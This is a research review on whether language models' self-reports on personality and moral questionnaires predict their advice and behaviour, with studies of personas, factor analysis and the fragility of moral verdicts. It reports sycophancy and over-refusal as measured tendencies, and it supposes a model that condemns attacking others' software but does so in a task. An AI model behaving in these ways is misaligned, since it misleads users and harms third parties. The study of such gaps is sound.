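About 24 percent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, compared with the 5 percent or so expected by chance at the usual threshold, so self-reports do seem to carry some information about behavior. But only 52 percent of the significant associations went in the direction that research on people predicts, and chance would give 50 percent. The trait labels therefore seem to be a poor guide to the direction of the effect. For example, a model with a high self-reported score for self-control might take more risks in the card game instead of fewer.

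Han and colleagues found that the associations between questionnaire scores and behavior changed across traits, tasks and model families, so a rule learned on some models would be unreliable on others. A consistent association could be useful even in the wrong direction. If self-reported caution always went with risk-taking, for example, a developer could reverse the score to predict behavior.

Larger models did somewhat better when the researchers counted how many associations ran in the same direction as in humans, whether or not they were statistically significant. The smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction for 43 to 50 percent of associations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 64 percent and GPT-4o for 68 percent. Qwen3 235B, the largest Qwen model, reached 82 percent and was the only one whose confidence interval excluded 50 percent, the level expected by chance. Even if all 12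 models were at chance level, the probability that at least one would stand out like this would be about one in four. The Qwen3 235B result is therefore a reason to test large models again, but it doesn't prove that their self-reports predict what they do.

These percentages measure something narrower than Jung and colleagues' correlations do. Han and colleagues analyzed each model separately, testing whether it took fewer risks in the runs where it rated itself more self-controlled. A model with a fixed disposition would give the same ratings in every run, leaving no variation to correlate with its choices. A poor match is therefore good evidence that small changes in a model's self-description don't predict small changes in its behavior, but much weaker evidence that the model has no lasting trait.

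### When only the self-description changes

Han and colleagues also used persona prompts to change the self-reports deliberately. One prompt described an agreeable character, and the researchers checked whether the model then rated itself as more agreeable and gave in more often to the user's moral opinion. They worked backward, with a statistical model that tried to tell from the scores whether the persona prompt had been present:

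log odds of the persona prompt = constant + β × standardized score + other terms.

A one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona prompt was present by exp(β), or about 52 (β = 3.95). For sycophancy, measured by the model's responses to disagreement about moral dilemmas, the same increase multiplied the odds by only 1.03 (β = 0.03), so it was almost no help in detecting the persona.

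The effect on sycophancy varied somewhat across the three ways Han and colleagues wrote the persona prompts. β ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and the effect was statistically significant in at least one case. A persona built around self-regulation also raised self-reported self-regulation, but it had no significant effect on risk-taking in the card game under any of the three methods.

This fits poorly with a simple version of the simulator view, in which a model becomes the character that the prompt describes. On that view, an agreeable character should both call itself agreeable and act that way. However, Serapio-García and colleagues found that persona prompts changed the social media posts models wrote, so the effect of a persona isn't limited to questionnaires. Personas may affect how a model writes more than what it decides.

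The task might also be a poor test of the persona. Han and colleagues expected agreeableness to increase conformity because it does in people, but an agreeable person can politely disagree about whether to sacrifice one life to save five. A model could likewise portray a kind and cooperative character well without changing its moral verdicts, so the unchanged behavior doesn't rule out a successful portrayal.

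### Scenarios written from the questionnaire

A skeptic could object that the tests and tasks in both studies have too little in common. Being agreeable differs from abandoning a moral verdict, as respecting authority does from giving advice about a manager. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) made the two more similar by basing its scenarios on the questionnaire statements themselves.

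The researchers started with 260 statements from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. These traits aren't moral foundations, although the empathy statements overlap with the care foundation, for example on protecting the less fortunate. They dropped statements that made no sense as advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, and turned the other 155 into statements about what the model recommends. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes became a recommendation to try this when upset with someone. The questionnaire therefore no longer asks a model about feelings it may not have.

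Gemini 3 then wrote 16 dilemmas for each statement, with one action that supports the statement and one that opposes it. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a discounted trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Three people reviewed each dilemma to make sure the two actions tested the statement, which left 2,262 dilemmas. Ten other people chose the action they thought was better. In the Iceland case, all ten preferred waiting, while Grok 4 told the user to book.

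Taubenfeld and colleagues tested 25 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model answered every dilemma 20 times in its own words and was told to recommend one action in no more than two sentences. Gemini 3 Flash judged which action the model had recommended, and its judgments matched the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked. It was a more reliable judge than GPT-4o was in the MFQ study, partly because the answers were short and had to take a side.

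The researchers compared advice with self-reports only on dilemmas where fewer than 70 percent of people agreed. In a clearer case, a model that generally favors considering other people's views might rightly advise against it because the other person's view is harmful, and this would wrongly count as an inconsistency. Leaving out the clear cases should have made the self-reports better predictors of the advice.

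The self-reports were still poor predictors of what the models recommended. Every model rated itself below 4 for impulsiveness on a scale from 1 to 7, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The self-reports also often failed to predict how the models ranked against each other on a trait. The relationship was even weaker when the researchers included the dilemmas with clear answers.

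The comparison between models is better evidence than the result for impulsiveness. A model can, without contradiction, recommend thinking before acting and still favor quick action in some close cases. How often it favors quick action depends partly on how attractive the dilemmas make that choice, so choosing it in half of them doesn't correspond to the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Comparing models avoids this problem because they all face the same dilemmas.

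Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested whether each model followed the statements it endorsed strongly more often than those it endorsed weakly. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative. They take this as a sign that the self-reports don't predict advice, but caution against concluding that models dependably do the opposite of what they say. The finding matters for moral profiles because a user who wants to know whether a model will put care above authority needs to predict how that model ranks its values.

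The models' self-reports didn't predict their advice, and randomness in the advice can't explain why. Even on dilemmas where people split evenly between two actions, a model's 20 answers agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time on average.

Different models also gave similar advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer to each dilemma from each of ten models from eight developers, and found at least 83 percent agreement on average, even where people were evenly divided. This leaves few differences for a questionnaire to predict. Questionnaires may rank leading models poorly partly because the models are so alike, and could still distinguish models that differ more.

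### From advice to action

All three studies measure the models' behavior only in text, such as advice, reference letters or moves in a described game. Models also work as agents on real computer systems, where a wrong choice can directly cause damage. A model that advises users to be cautious might be less careful when it has its own task to finish.

A model might tell researchers that attacking a stranger's software project would be harmful, then attack such a project when they give it a security task.

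This would be a serious gap between a moral judgment and an action, but one model in one scenario couldn't show whether judgments predict actions in general. Suppose a model that condemns such attacks carries them out in 20 percent of runs, while a model that sees nothing wrong with them does so in 60 percent. The first model acts against its stated judgment whenever it attacks, yet the judgments correctly predict which model attacks more often. Researchers would need to give many models the same moral questions and the same scenario to find out whether real models follow this pattern.

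## Does poor prediction mean a bad test or no profile?

Jung and colleagues found that models' moral scores poorly predict the advice the models give, and Han and colleagues found much the same for personality scores and behavior. The lack of a stable profile is only one of at least five possible causes. The table lists what we would expect to find if each were the cause. A construct is the characteristic that psychologists want a test to measure, such as extraversion or respect for authority.

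| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The test is noisy | Scores predict behavior once researchers average enough answers or correct for the noise |
| The constructs are borrowed from humans | Models' answers don't group together as people's do, and questions about ways in which models really differ predict behavior |
| The items are too general | Questions about one specific behavior predict that behavior |
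| Training shapes self-descriptions separately from behavior | Self-descriptions and behavior are each consistent but unrelated, even when the questions suit models |
| Behavior has no stable profile | Observers can't agree on how models differ, or the differences disappear when the situation changes |

Several of these could be true at once.

### Do human constructs fit models?

Scoring the MFQ on five foundations assumes that answers to the six authority items share something that answers to the care items lack. Psychologists check such assumptions with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations among many items. For example, if people who say they enjoy parties also tend to say they start conversations, a single factor of extraversion could explain both answers.

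Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, give a simple version of the model behind this method. For one item and one trait, it is

x = λw + ε,

where x is the respondent's answer, w is their level of the trait, λ is the item's loading on the factor, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. If the scores are standardized and the errors are independent, two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Items that load on unrelated factors shouldn't correlate at all. In an exploratory analysis, researchers search for the factors that best fit the correlations. In a confirmatory analysis, they state in advance which items belong together and check how well the data agree.

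To compare models with people, researchers also need measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of a trait answer in the same way whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

P(x | w, group) = P(x | w).

Suppose a person and a model respect authority equally, but the model tends to agree with whatever it reads. The model will get a higher authority score, so the test isn't invariant and the two scores aren't comparable.

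Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item Big Five questionnaire and collected 100 completed copies per model in each of three settings. People's answers to this questionnaire fall into five clear groups, one for each trait, but none of the models' answers did so in any setting. On a second questionnaire, the models tended to agree with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. On a scale of this tendency, where strongly agreeing with everything would score 4, a sample of about a million people averaged close to zero, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two models about 1.5.

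Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared the answers of 365 people in Britain on two questionnaires with those of three GPT models, which each completed them about 400 times. On a test of dark traits such as sadism and entitlement, the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lacked the correlations that an underlying factor would produce. On a 60-item personality test, the confirmatory analysis gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. The human answers fitted the expected six factors only moderately well. Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires don't measure similar constructs in models and people, and that the constructs may not exist in models at all.

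That last claim is hard to support with factor analysis, because the method needs a population of respondents who differ from each other. If one very extraverted woman completed a questionnaire 400 times, she would give nearly the same answers each time, and the analysis would find no extraversion factor. Peereboom and colleagues recognize this problem and assume for their study that a model is a population, with each run drawing a new respondent from it. But the runs differed only in temperature and random sampling. The researchers had to drop the third model, GPT-4 Turbo, because it answered some items identically every time, as a respondent with a settled character would.

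Sühr and colleagues also got too little variation when they only repeated the questionnaire. They created more variation by adding personas or by fixing the model's answer to the first question. With personas, the analysis tests whether a model has learned which characteristics go together in people, and these three models evidently hadn't learned this well. Serapio-García and colleagues, who also used personas, decided that conventional factor analysis was not appropriate for checking their tests. They ran an exploratory version on the 13 models whose answers were correlated enough. Larger models and instruction-trained models came closer to the expected structure. They too hope for tests designed for language models.

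The missing factors are a good reason not to interpret a model's score as we would a person's. But they are only weak evidence that models have no traits, because a trait of the trained model should look the same in every run. Researchers need to compare many different models to find such traits.

### A questionnaire about how models behave

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used such a population, with 25 models from 17 developers. Contreras also replaced the human constructs with 12 tendencies on which earlier research suggests that models differ, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily with users and adding detail that nobody asked for. The questionnaire has 240 statements for the model to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse," and 60 scenarios with four possible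 responses each. Each model answered every item 30 times at a temperature of 1, always in a new conversation.

A factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that fitted them best. The factors are:

- responsiveness, or adapting to the user and engaging with them
- deference, or staying within the request and withholding judgment
- guardedness, or caution and refusal
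- boldness, or giving original and opinionated answers
- verbosity, or adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help.

The same factors appeared in both halves of the runs. Contreras compared the two sets of loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when their patterns are identical, and found a value of at least 0.957 for every factor. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93. None of the factors had a clear counterpart among the Big Five.

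These values of alpha come from differences between models. When Contreras calculated alpha from the 30 runs of a single model, most values were close to zero. Peereboom and colleagues tested each of their models separately. A researcher who did the same with one of Contreras's models could have concluded that the questionnaire measured nothing.

To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests. In one, a novelist wants a realistic scene in which the hero gets a fake driver's license. In another, the user asks how many litter boxes two cats need. Each model answered each request five times, which gave 2,500 replies. Then 151 people rated 300 of the replies on five statements, one for each factor. The statement for guardedness was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked." Three language models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rated all the replies on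 the same statements, except that none rated replies from its own developer's models.

The table shows correlations across the 25 models. The last column corrects the first for random error.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and human ratings, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
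| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 | | |

People and model judges agreed reasonably well about how the models behave, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-descriptions barely correlated with the human ratings, at 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18). For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

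Verbosity is the exception, though its interval is wide (−0.18 to 0.70). Models that described themselves as verbose did not write noticeably more words (0.12), but they offered further help somewhat more often (0.35), and several of the verbosity statements are directly about such offers.

If Contreras had used only model judges, self-reports would have seemed to predict responsiveness. They correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Controlling for length and formatting didn't reduce the agreement with the model judges, and Contreras suggests that both the self-reports and the judges' ratings may reflect an idea, learned in training, of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about studies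 that use only a language model to judge behavior.

### How much could noise hide?

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. The attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, gives the size of this effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of behavior measure).

For guardedness, the questionnaire's alpha is 0.936 and the reliability of the human ratings is 0.62. Even if self-reports and behavior were perfectly related, the expected correlation would be

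√(0.936 × 0.62) ≈ 0.76.

Contreras instead measures the questionnaire's reliability by its stability across runs and gets a ceiling of 0.78. The observed correlation was −0.14, and dividing it by either ceiling gives −0.18. Noise can shrink a positive correlation toward zero, but it can't turn a strong one into a weak negative one. If the true correlation were 0.5, we would expect to observe about 0.38, well above the confidence interval of −0.49 to 0.16.

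Random noise therefore doesn't explain the gap for guardedness. A lack of differences between models doesn't explain it either, because people and model judges both saw differences. An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for guardedness, but it came from a scoring error that Contreras has since corrected.

The formula deals only with random error, though. A steady response bias counts as reliability, and the questionnaire offers little protection against one. Agreeing with any statement on the guardedness, boldness or verbosity scale raises the score, and agreeing with any statement on the responsiveness or deference scale lowers it. If some models agree with statements more readily than others, they will differ reliably on all five scales, however they behave in conversation. Contreras found gaps of at most 0.22 points between statements written in opposite directions,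 which suggests that the bias is small, but acknowledges that it may inflate the reliability figures.

The guardedness ratings may also measure something different from what the guardedness scale measures. Only six of the scale's 16 statements are about refusing or treating requests as risky, and several others describe an impersonal style. The raters judged whether the AI held back, but many of the requests gave it no reason to. A rater might see a short answer about when the Roman Empire fell as holding back. On the four requests intended to bring out guardedness, the correlation with self-reports was 0.35. Contreras treats this as a lead for further research because the estimate rests on only six to nine ratings per model and has an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. It does suggest that self-reports might predict behavior better when the questions match the situation more closely.

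### Questions about one specific behavior

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested the effect of matching the questionnaire more closely to the behavior. Their questionnaire is based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, in which people's intentions lead to their behavior and depend on their attitudes, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Its items name the behavior and its setting, such as intending to flip cards carefully in this card game, while a Big Five item might only ask whether the respondent is cautious. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47, while the correlation for broad traits rarely exceeds 0.20.

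The researchers tested 11 models on versions of the four tasks from Han and colleagues' earlier study: the card game and the tests of confidence in factual answers (which they call honesty), sycophancy about moral dilemmas, and implicit bias.

For each task, the researchers wrote questionnaires about two contrasting policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains in the card game. Each model completed both questionnaires under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed. This gave 54 pairs of scores per model and task, each pairing a score for how the model described itself with a score for how well its behavior matched the policy. The researchers calculated the correlation within each model and combined the results. The questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation in one version and in separate conversations with the same settings in the other.

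The table shows the strongest combined correlation for each task. The last column shows how closely a model's behavior in one version matched its behavior in the other.

| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior across the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
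| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, the best Big Five trait for each of the first three tasks reached only 0.06 or 0.07. Unreliable answers don't explain this failure. When the models answered with persona prompts, alpha for the Big Five scales averaged between 0.79 and 0.86, about the same as in people, and the scales still didn't predict behavior.

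When Kocielnik and colleagues pooled the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, whose self-reports had looked the most promising in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The researchers then replaced the 27 settings with 30 personas, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a Jamaican woman studying education policy. The personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations. For intentions, the correlation between the two versions rose from 0.53 to 0.67. But no model that had lost its link between self-report and behavior regained it. In separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38, and the correlation for sycophancy rose only to 0.09.

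### Priming or a common cause?

Self-reports and behavior could be correlated for two reasons. They may have a common cause, such as a lasting tendency in the trained weights. Alternatively, the questionnaire may prime the behavior. A model that has just answered questions about independent judgment still has those questions and its answers in its context when it responds to the next dilemma, and this can affect what it writes. If the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations, a correlation produced by a common cause should remain, while one produced by priming should disappear.

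The sycophancy results fit a priming explanation well. After a questionnaire about independent judgment, the models almost never gave in to the other opinion. They gave in 43 percent of the time after a questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, and 55 percent of the time with no questionnaire in the conversation. Three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, went from almost never giving in to nearly always doing so. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions neither independent judgment nor deferring, reduced the rate to 17 percent. Testing for sycophancy straight after a questionnaire could therefore seriously underestimate it.

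The correlation for honesty looks more like the result of a common cause, since most of it remained, on average, in separate conversations. But the correlation in those conversations varied widely between models, from 0.86 or more in three models to 0.15 or less in seven.

The design also makes extreme correlations easy to get. Suppose a model always rates one policy 6 out of 7 and the other 3, and its behavior always matches the first policy better. Its 54 pairs of scores form two clusters, and the correlation is close to 1. If its behavior always matched the other policy better, the correlation would be close to −1. In either case, the 54 pairs provide little more information than one comparison. Kocielnik and colleagues report clusters of this kind for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias. A few models could therefore show high correlations by luck, and the two that stayed coherent may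 not stay coherent on new tasks.

The negative correlations for implicit bias could also have a simple explanation. If a model approves of sorting words without bias but makes stereotyped associations regardless of what it has just read, its behavior will always match the policy it likes less. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the result to people whose efforts to suppress a bias make it stronger, but they found a weak positive relationship (0.16) when they correlated changes in the self-reports directly with changes in the bias score. The consistency figure of 0.98 is more informative because it shows that the models' associations hardly depended on whether a questionnaire came first.

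The clusters also affect the comparison with the Big Five, because Big Five items don't mention a policy and so their scores had no jump between policies to produce a high correlation. The card game is the fairest comparison, since its scores varied within each policy as well as between policies. In the same conversation, the specific items did better than the Big Five, at 0.22 against 0.06, but in separate conversations they reached only 0.12. So there is evidence that specific questions help, but it is weaker than the honesty figures suggest.

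### Differences within models and between models

Kocielnik and colleagues addressed a different question from Contreras. They looked for correlations within each model, as Han and colleagues had done earlier, while Contreras compared models with each other, as Jung and colleagues did.

Within models, neuroticism scores had almost no relationship with choices in the card game (0.02). But across the 11 models in Kocielnik and colleagues' study, those with higher average neuroticism turned over fewer cards, as the researchers had predicted from studies of people. This result may not replicate, because it was one of eight comparisons between models and the only other significant one contradicted the researchers' prediction. Still, it illustrates why poor prediction within models can't settle whether scores distinguish between models.

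Supporters of the trait view could have accepted that scores don't follow small changes within a model and still expected them to rank different models correctly. The failures make this simple defense less plausible. Contreras used a large set of models, a reliable questionnaire and behavior on which observers agreed, and four of the five scales still failed.

### Which explanations apply to moral traits?

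Neither study used a moral questionnaire, so their results apply to moral profiles only by analogy.

The evidence makes noise a less likely general explanation, but noise could still matter for moral advice. The models Jung and colleagues tested gave such similar advice that small scoring errors could change their ranking. Suppose the MFQ's reliability is 0.9 and that of the advice scores is only 0.3. The highest correlation we could expect is √(0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.52, and a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.26. With 16 models, we couldn't distinguish that from zero. To test for noise, researchers would need to split each model's advice into two halves and check how well the scores from each half agree, as Contreras did with the human ratings.

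Borrowed constructs are also less likely to be the whole explanation, since Contreras replaced them and the gap remained. Taubenfeld and colleagues reworded human items as recommendations a model might give and got a similar result. But nobody in these studies built a moral questionnaire from the ways models differ. Such a questionnaire might include questions about whether the model would follow an operator's instructions against a user's interests, or report a user's wrongdoing. The MFQ's question about a soldier's orders covers these situations only very indirectly, and models' answers about them might predict more of their choices.

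Some evidence suggests that the questionnaire items are too general. Specific items predicted behavior in the card game better than the Big Five did, at least when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. But Taubenfeld and colleagues wrote their dilemmas from the questionnaire statements themselves and still found poor prediction. To test specific items for moral traits, researchers could ask a model whether it would advise someone to report a colleague, then request that advice in a separate conversation. Even if the answer predicted the advice, a question that specific is close to a sample of the behavior itself. If only such questions predict what a model does, a profile of five general scores loses most of its usefulness.

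Training may shape a model's self-descriptions separately from its behavior. This explanation best fits the guardedness result, where both measures are reliable but unrelated. Contreras suggests that post-training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behavior match. The persona results are compatible with this, since personas changed how models described themselves more than how they behaved. But neither study changed a model's training, so the support is indirect.

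One of Contreras's results complicates this explanation. The 240 statements and the 60 scenarios covered the same 12 tendencies, yet the models' rankings on the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. If training had given each model one coherent picture of itself, the rankings should have been more similar. Perhaps the picture appears only when a model rates statements about itself. Researchers could test this directly by training a model to describe itself as more respectful of authority, without any examples of advice, and checking whether its advice changes. They could then train a model on advice alone and check whether its self-description changes.

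The last explanation is that behavior has no stable profile, and the evidence for this differs by behavior. For guardedness, boldness, responsiveness and verbosity, the agreement between people and model judges counts against it, at least across Contreras's 20 requests. Both groups rated replies to the same requests, so their agreement doesn't show that the models would differ in the same way on new ones. For sycophancy, the evidence supports the explanation, because a questionnaire earlier in the conversation was enough to reverse some models' behavior. The sycophancy task used moral dilemmas, but it measured whether models gave up their verdicts under pressure, not which values the verdicts favored. This leaves open whether a model that isn't under pressure gives care or authority the same weight from one situation to the next.

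## Is the moral behavior of models itself stable?

Models may have a stable moral profile even though moral questionnaires fail to predict their choices. Similarly, if a woman calls herself generous but leaves a poor tip at every restaurant, her questionnaire answers would be a bad guide to her next tip, but a waiter who had served her three times could predict it easily. To find out whether models have such a profile, researchers need to watch what they do in many situations and see whether any pattern lasts. The answer may depend on the behavior. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, models' implicit biases were almost identical in two versions of the test, but their sycophancy in one version didn't predict their sycophancy in the other.

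### The person–situation debate

Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people since 1968, when Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*. Mischel reviewed studies that measured one supposed trait in several situations and found that the correlations between situations rarely exceeded about 0.3. In the best known of these studies, from the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. The correlations between different tests were around 0.2, so a child who was dishonest in one test was only a little more likely than others to be dishonest in another.

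The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris applied this evidence to ethics around the turn of the century. Harman doubted that people have ordinary character traits at all. Doris accepted narrow ones, so that someone might be dependably honest in exams but not in general. Their position, called situationism, also relies on experiments in which trivial circumstances affect how people treat each other. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the smell of cinnamon rolls can make people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower can make them less so. Some critics dispute the experiments. Others reply that virtue is a skill few people master, so the evidence shows only that virtuous traits are rare.

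Experiments like these compare groups, so they can show that a smell affects helping on average, but not whether the people who help most near a bakery also help most elsewhere. In 2001 the psychologist William Fleeson published studies that followed individuals. People reported how they were behaving several times a day for about two weeks. Most were talkative at some moments and withdrawn at others, yet each person's average barely changed from one week to the next. Fleeson proposed that a trait is a distribution of momentary states, so an extravert is someone who acts extraverted more often than other people do. The equivalent for a language model is a rate, such as how often it cheats or takes the user's side in a quarrel.

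### Predictable averages, unpredictable acts

Defenders of traits, notably Seymour Epstein in 1979, replied to Mischel that a single act is like a single item on a questionnaire. Nobody expects one item to measure much, and the remedy is to add up many. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the effect of doing so. If any two behaviors correlate at r across respondents, the total of k behaviors has a reliability of

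R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

When single behaviors correlate with each other at only 0.2, a total over 20 of them still has a reliability of 4/4.8, or about 0.83. So if two researchers watched the same people in different sets of 20 situations, their totals would correlate at about 0.83.

The same total still predicts a single new behavior poorly. The correlation between them is √0.83 × √0.2, or about 0.41, and more observation could not raise it above √0.2, or about 0.45. Mischel and Epstein were therefore both right, because a respondent can have a reliable average even when its individual acts are hard to predict.

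Aggregating a model's choices can measure its general moral behavior only if the situations vary. Twenty runs of one scenario give a reliable figure only for that scenario, and twenty dilemmas about bosses only for dilemmas of that kind.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in people's writing. It estimated 26 psychological scores, covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk, for 1,667 Reddit users, using three posts from each user in different forums. About 26 percent of the variance was between people and 74 percent between posts by the same person. By the formula above, an average over 20 posts would still have a reliability of about 0.88. The 74 percent includes measurement error, probably a lot, because the study's two methods of scoring the same trait from the same post correlated at only 0.06.

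### The same quarrel, told differently

The most detailed evidence on models' moral verdicts comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, with a fifth option for cases they couldn't judge.

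Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Two changed the viewpoint, one by retelling the story in the third person and the other by keeping the first person but dropping the forum's slang. Six added a persuasive line, for example that most people the narrator had talked to thought the narrator had overreacted. On a smaller sample, the researchers left the posts unchanged and varied how they asked for the verdict. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

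| Model | Disagreement among three identical runs | Surface edits | Change of viewpoint | Added persuasion | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved to system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% |
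| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits change verdicts no more than chance does, but their comparison slightly understates the effect of the edits. The figure for identical runs counts a dilemma if any one of three runs disagrees, while the other figures compare a single new run with the majority verdict. A new run of the original post would differ from the majority at only a third to two-thirds of the rate in the first column. For GPT-4.1 that is at most 2.6 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after surface edits. So surface edits probably do change some verdicts, though not many.

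A new viewpoint clearly changes more, but it is harder to say whether it should. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and found the central conflict intact in all of them, but a reader might reasonably trust a participant's account less than an outsider's. The rewrites also replace the forum's blunt question with "Am I at fault?", which is a slightly different question. The researchers concede that a new viewpoint can change how deliberate an act seems or how close the people are to each other.

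Most of the changes happened in close cases. One man wrote that he had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which often makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended by claiming that he had done nothing wrong, instead of asking whether he had, those three blamed him. Verdicts that blamed the other party changed the least. In every model, verdicts were most likely to flip after an edit on the dilemmas where repeated runs disagreed. Huang found a similar pattern with yes-or-no questions, where the format reversed close calls but not firm ones.

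Individual verdicts can flip while the model's overall tendencies stay the same. Suppose a model blames the narrator in 300 of 1,000 posts. If an edit makes it excuse 40 of those narrators and blame 40 others, 8 percent of its verdicts have flipped, but its rate of blame is still 30 percent. The flips after surface edits largely cancelled out in this way. Changing the viewpoint did alter the average, shifting verdicts from blaming one side toward blaming both or neither.

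The request for a verdict also mattered. When the researchers sent only the post, with no instructions, the share of replies that put the narrator at fault fell from 38 to 9 percent, and 21 percent of replies gave no verdict. The researchers suggest that the "moral judge" in such studies is a persona that the instructions bring out. Similarly, someone who hears about a friend's quarrel may offer comfort, but would assign blame on a jury. That person still has values, but we would need to know the situation to predict their response.

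Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also say that the way of asking had the largest influence in their study. This is fair for the reply without instructions, which changed 55 percent of verdicts, but doubtful for the other two changes. The smaller sample contained equal numbers of each verdict, whereas more than half the verdicts in the full set put the other party at fault. The smaller sample therefore had a much larger share of fragile cases, so its 22 or 23 percent is hard to compare with the 24.3 percent for viewpoint.

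### Stories that shouldn't matter

Shaw and colleagues copied the situationist experiments more directly. They put a short story before a moral question, in place of a smell or a noise. Ten stories were pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant, and all were written in the second person and unrelated to the question. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man at a train station grabs your sleeve. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and read the probability the model gave each answer instead of sampling answers.

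In one test, four models chose between two actions, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run or ignoring them. In clear-cut cases, all four chose the right action at least 96 percent of the time when they read no story first. After an unpleasant story, Llama 3.2 3B did so only 66 percent of the time. This is the widely quoted drop of 30 percentage points, but a neutral story also lowered the figure to 75 percent, so unpleasantness did not cause most of the drop. The other three models lost between one and three points, and GPT-4.1 still chose correctly 98.6 percent of the time. Where both actions broke some moral rule, the probabilities of choosing each action changed by 10 to 21 points on average, and in each model pleasant, neutral and unpleasant stories changed them by similar amounts.

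In a second test, the models had to judge other people's behavior in 500 everyday situations as good, acceptable or wrong. The table shows the average probability of "wrong".

| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51% | 34% | 47% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 48% | 52% | 75% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56% | 35% | 43% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 47% | 61% | 87% |

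Here emotional tone had a large effect, including on GPT-4.1, whose probability of answering "wrong" was 25 points higher after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. A model that hardly ever chooses the wrong action itself can thus judge others much more harshly for no good reason.

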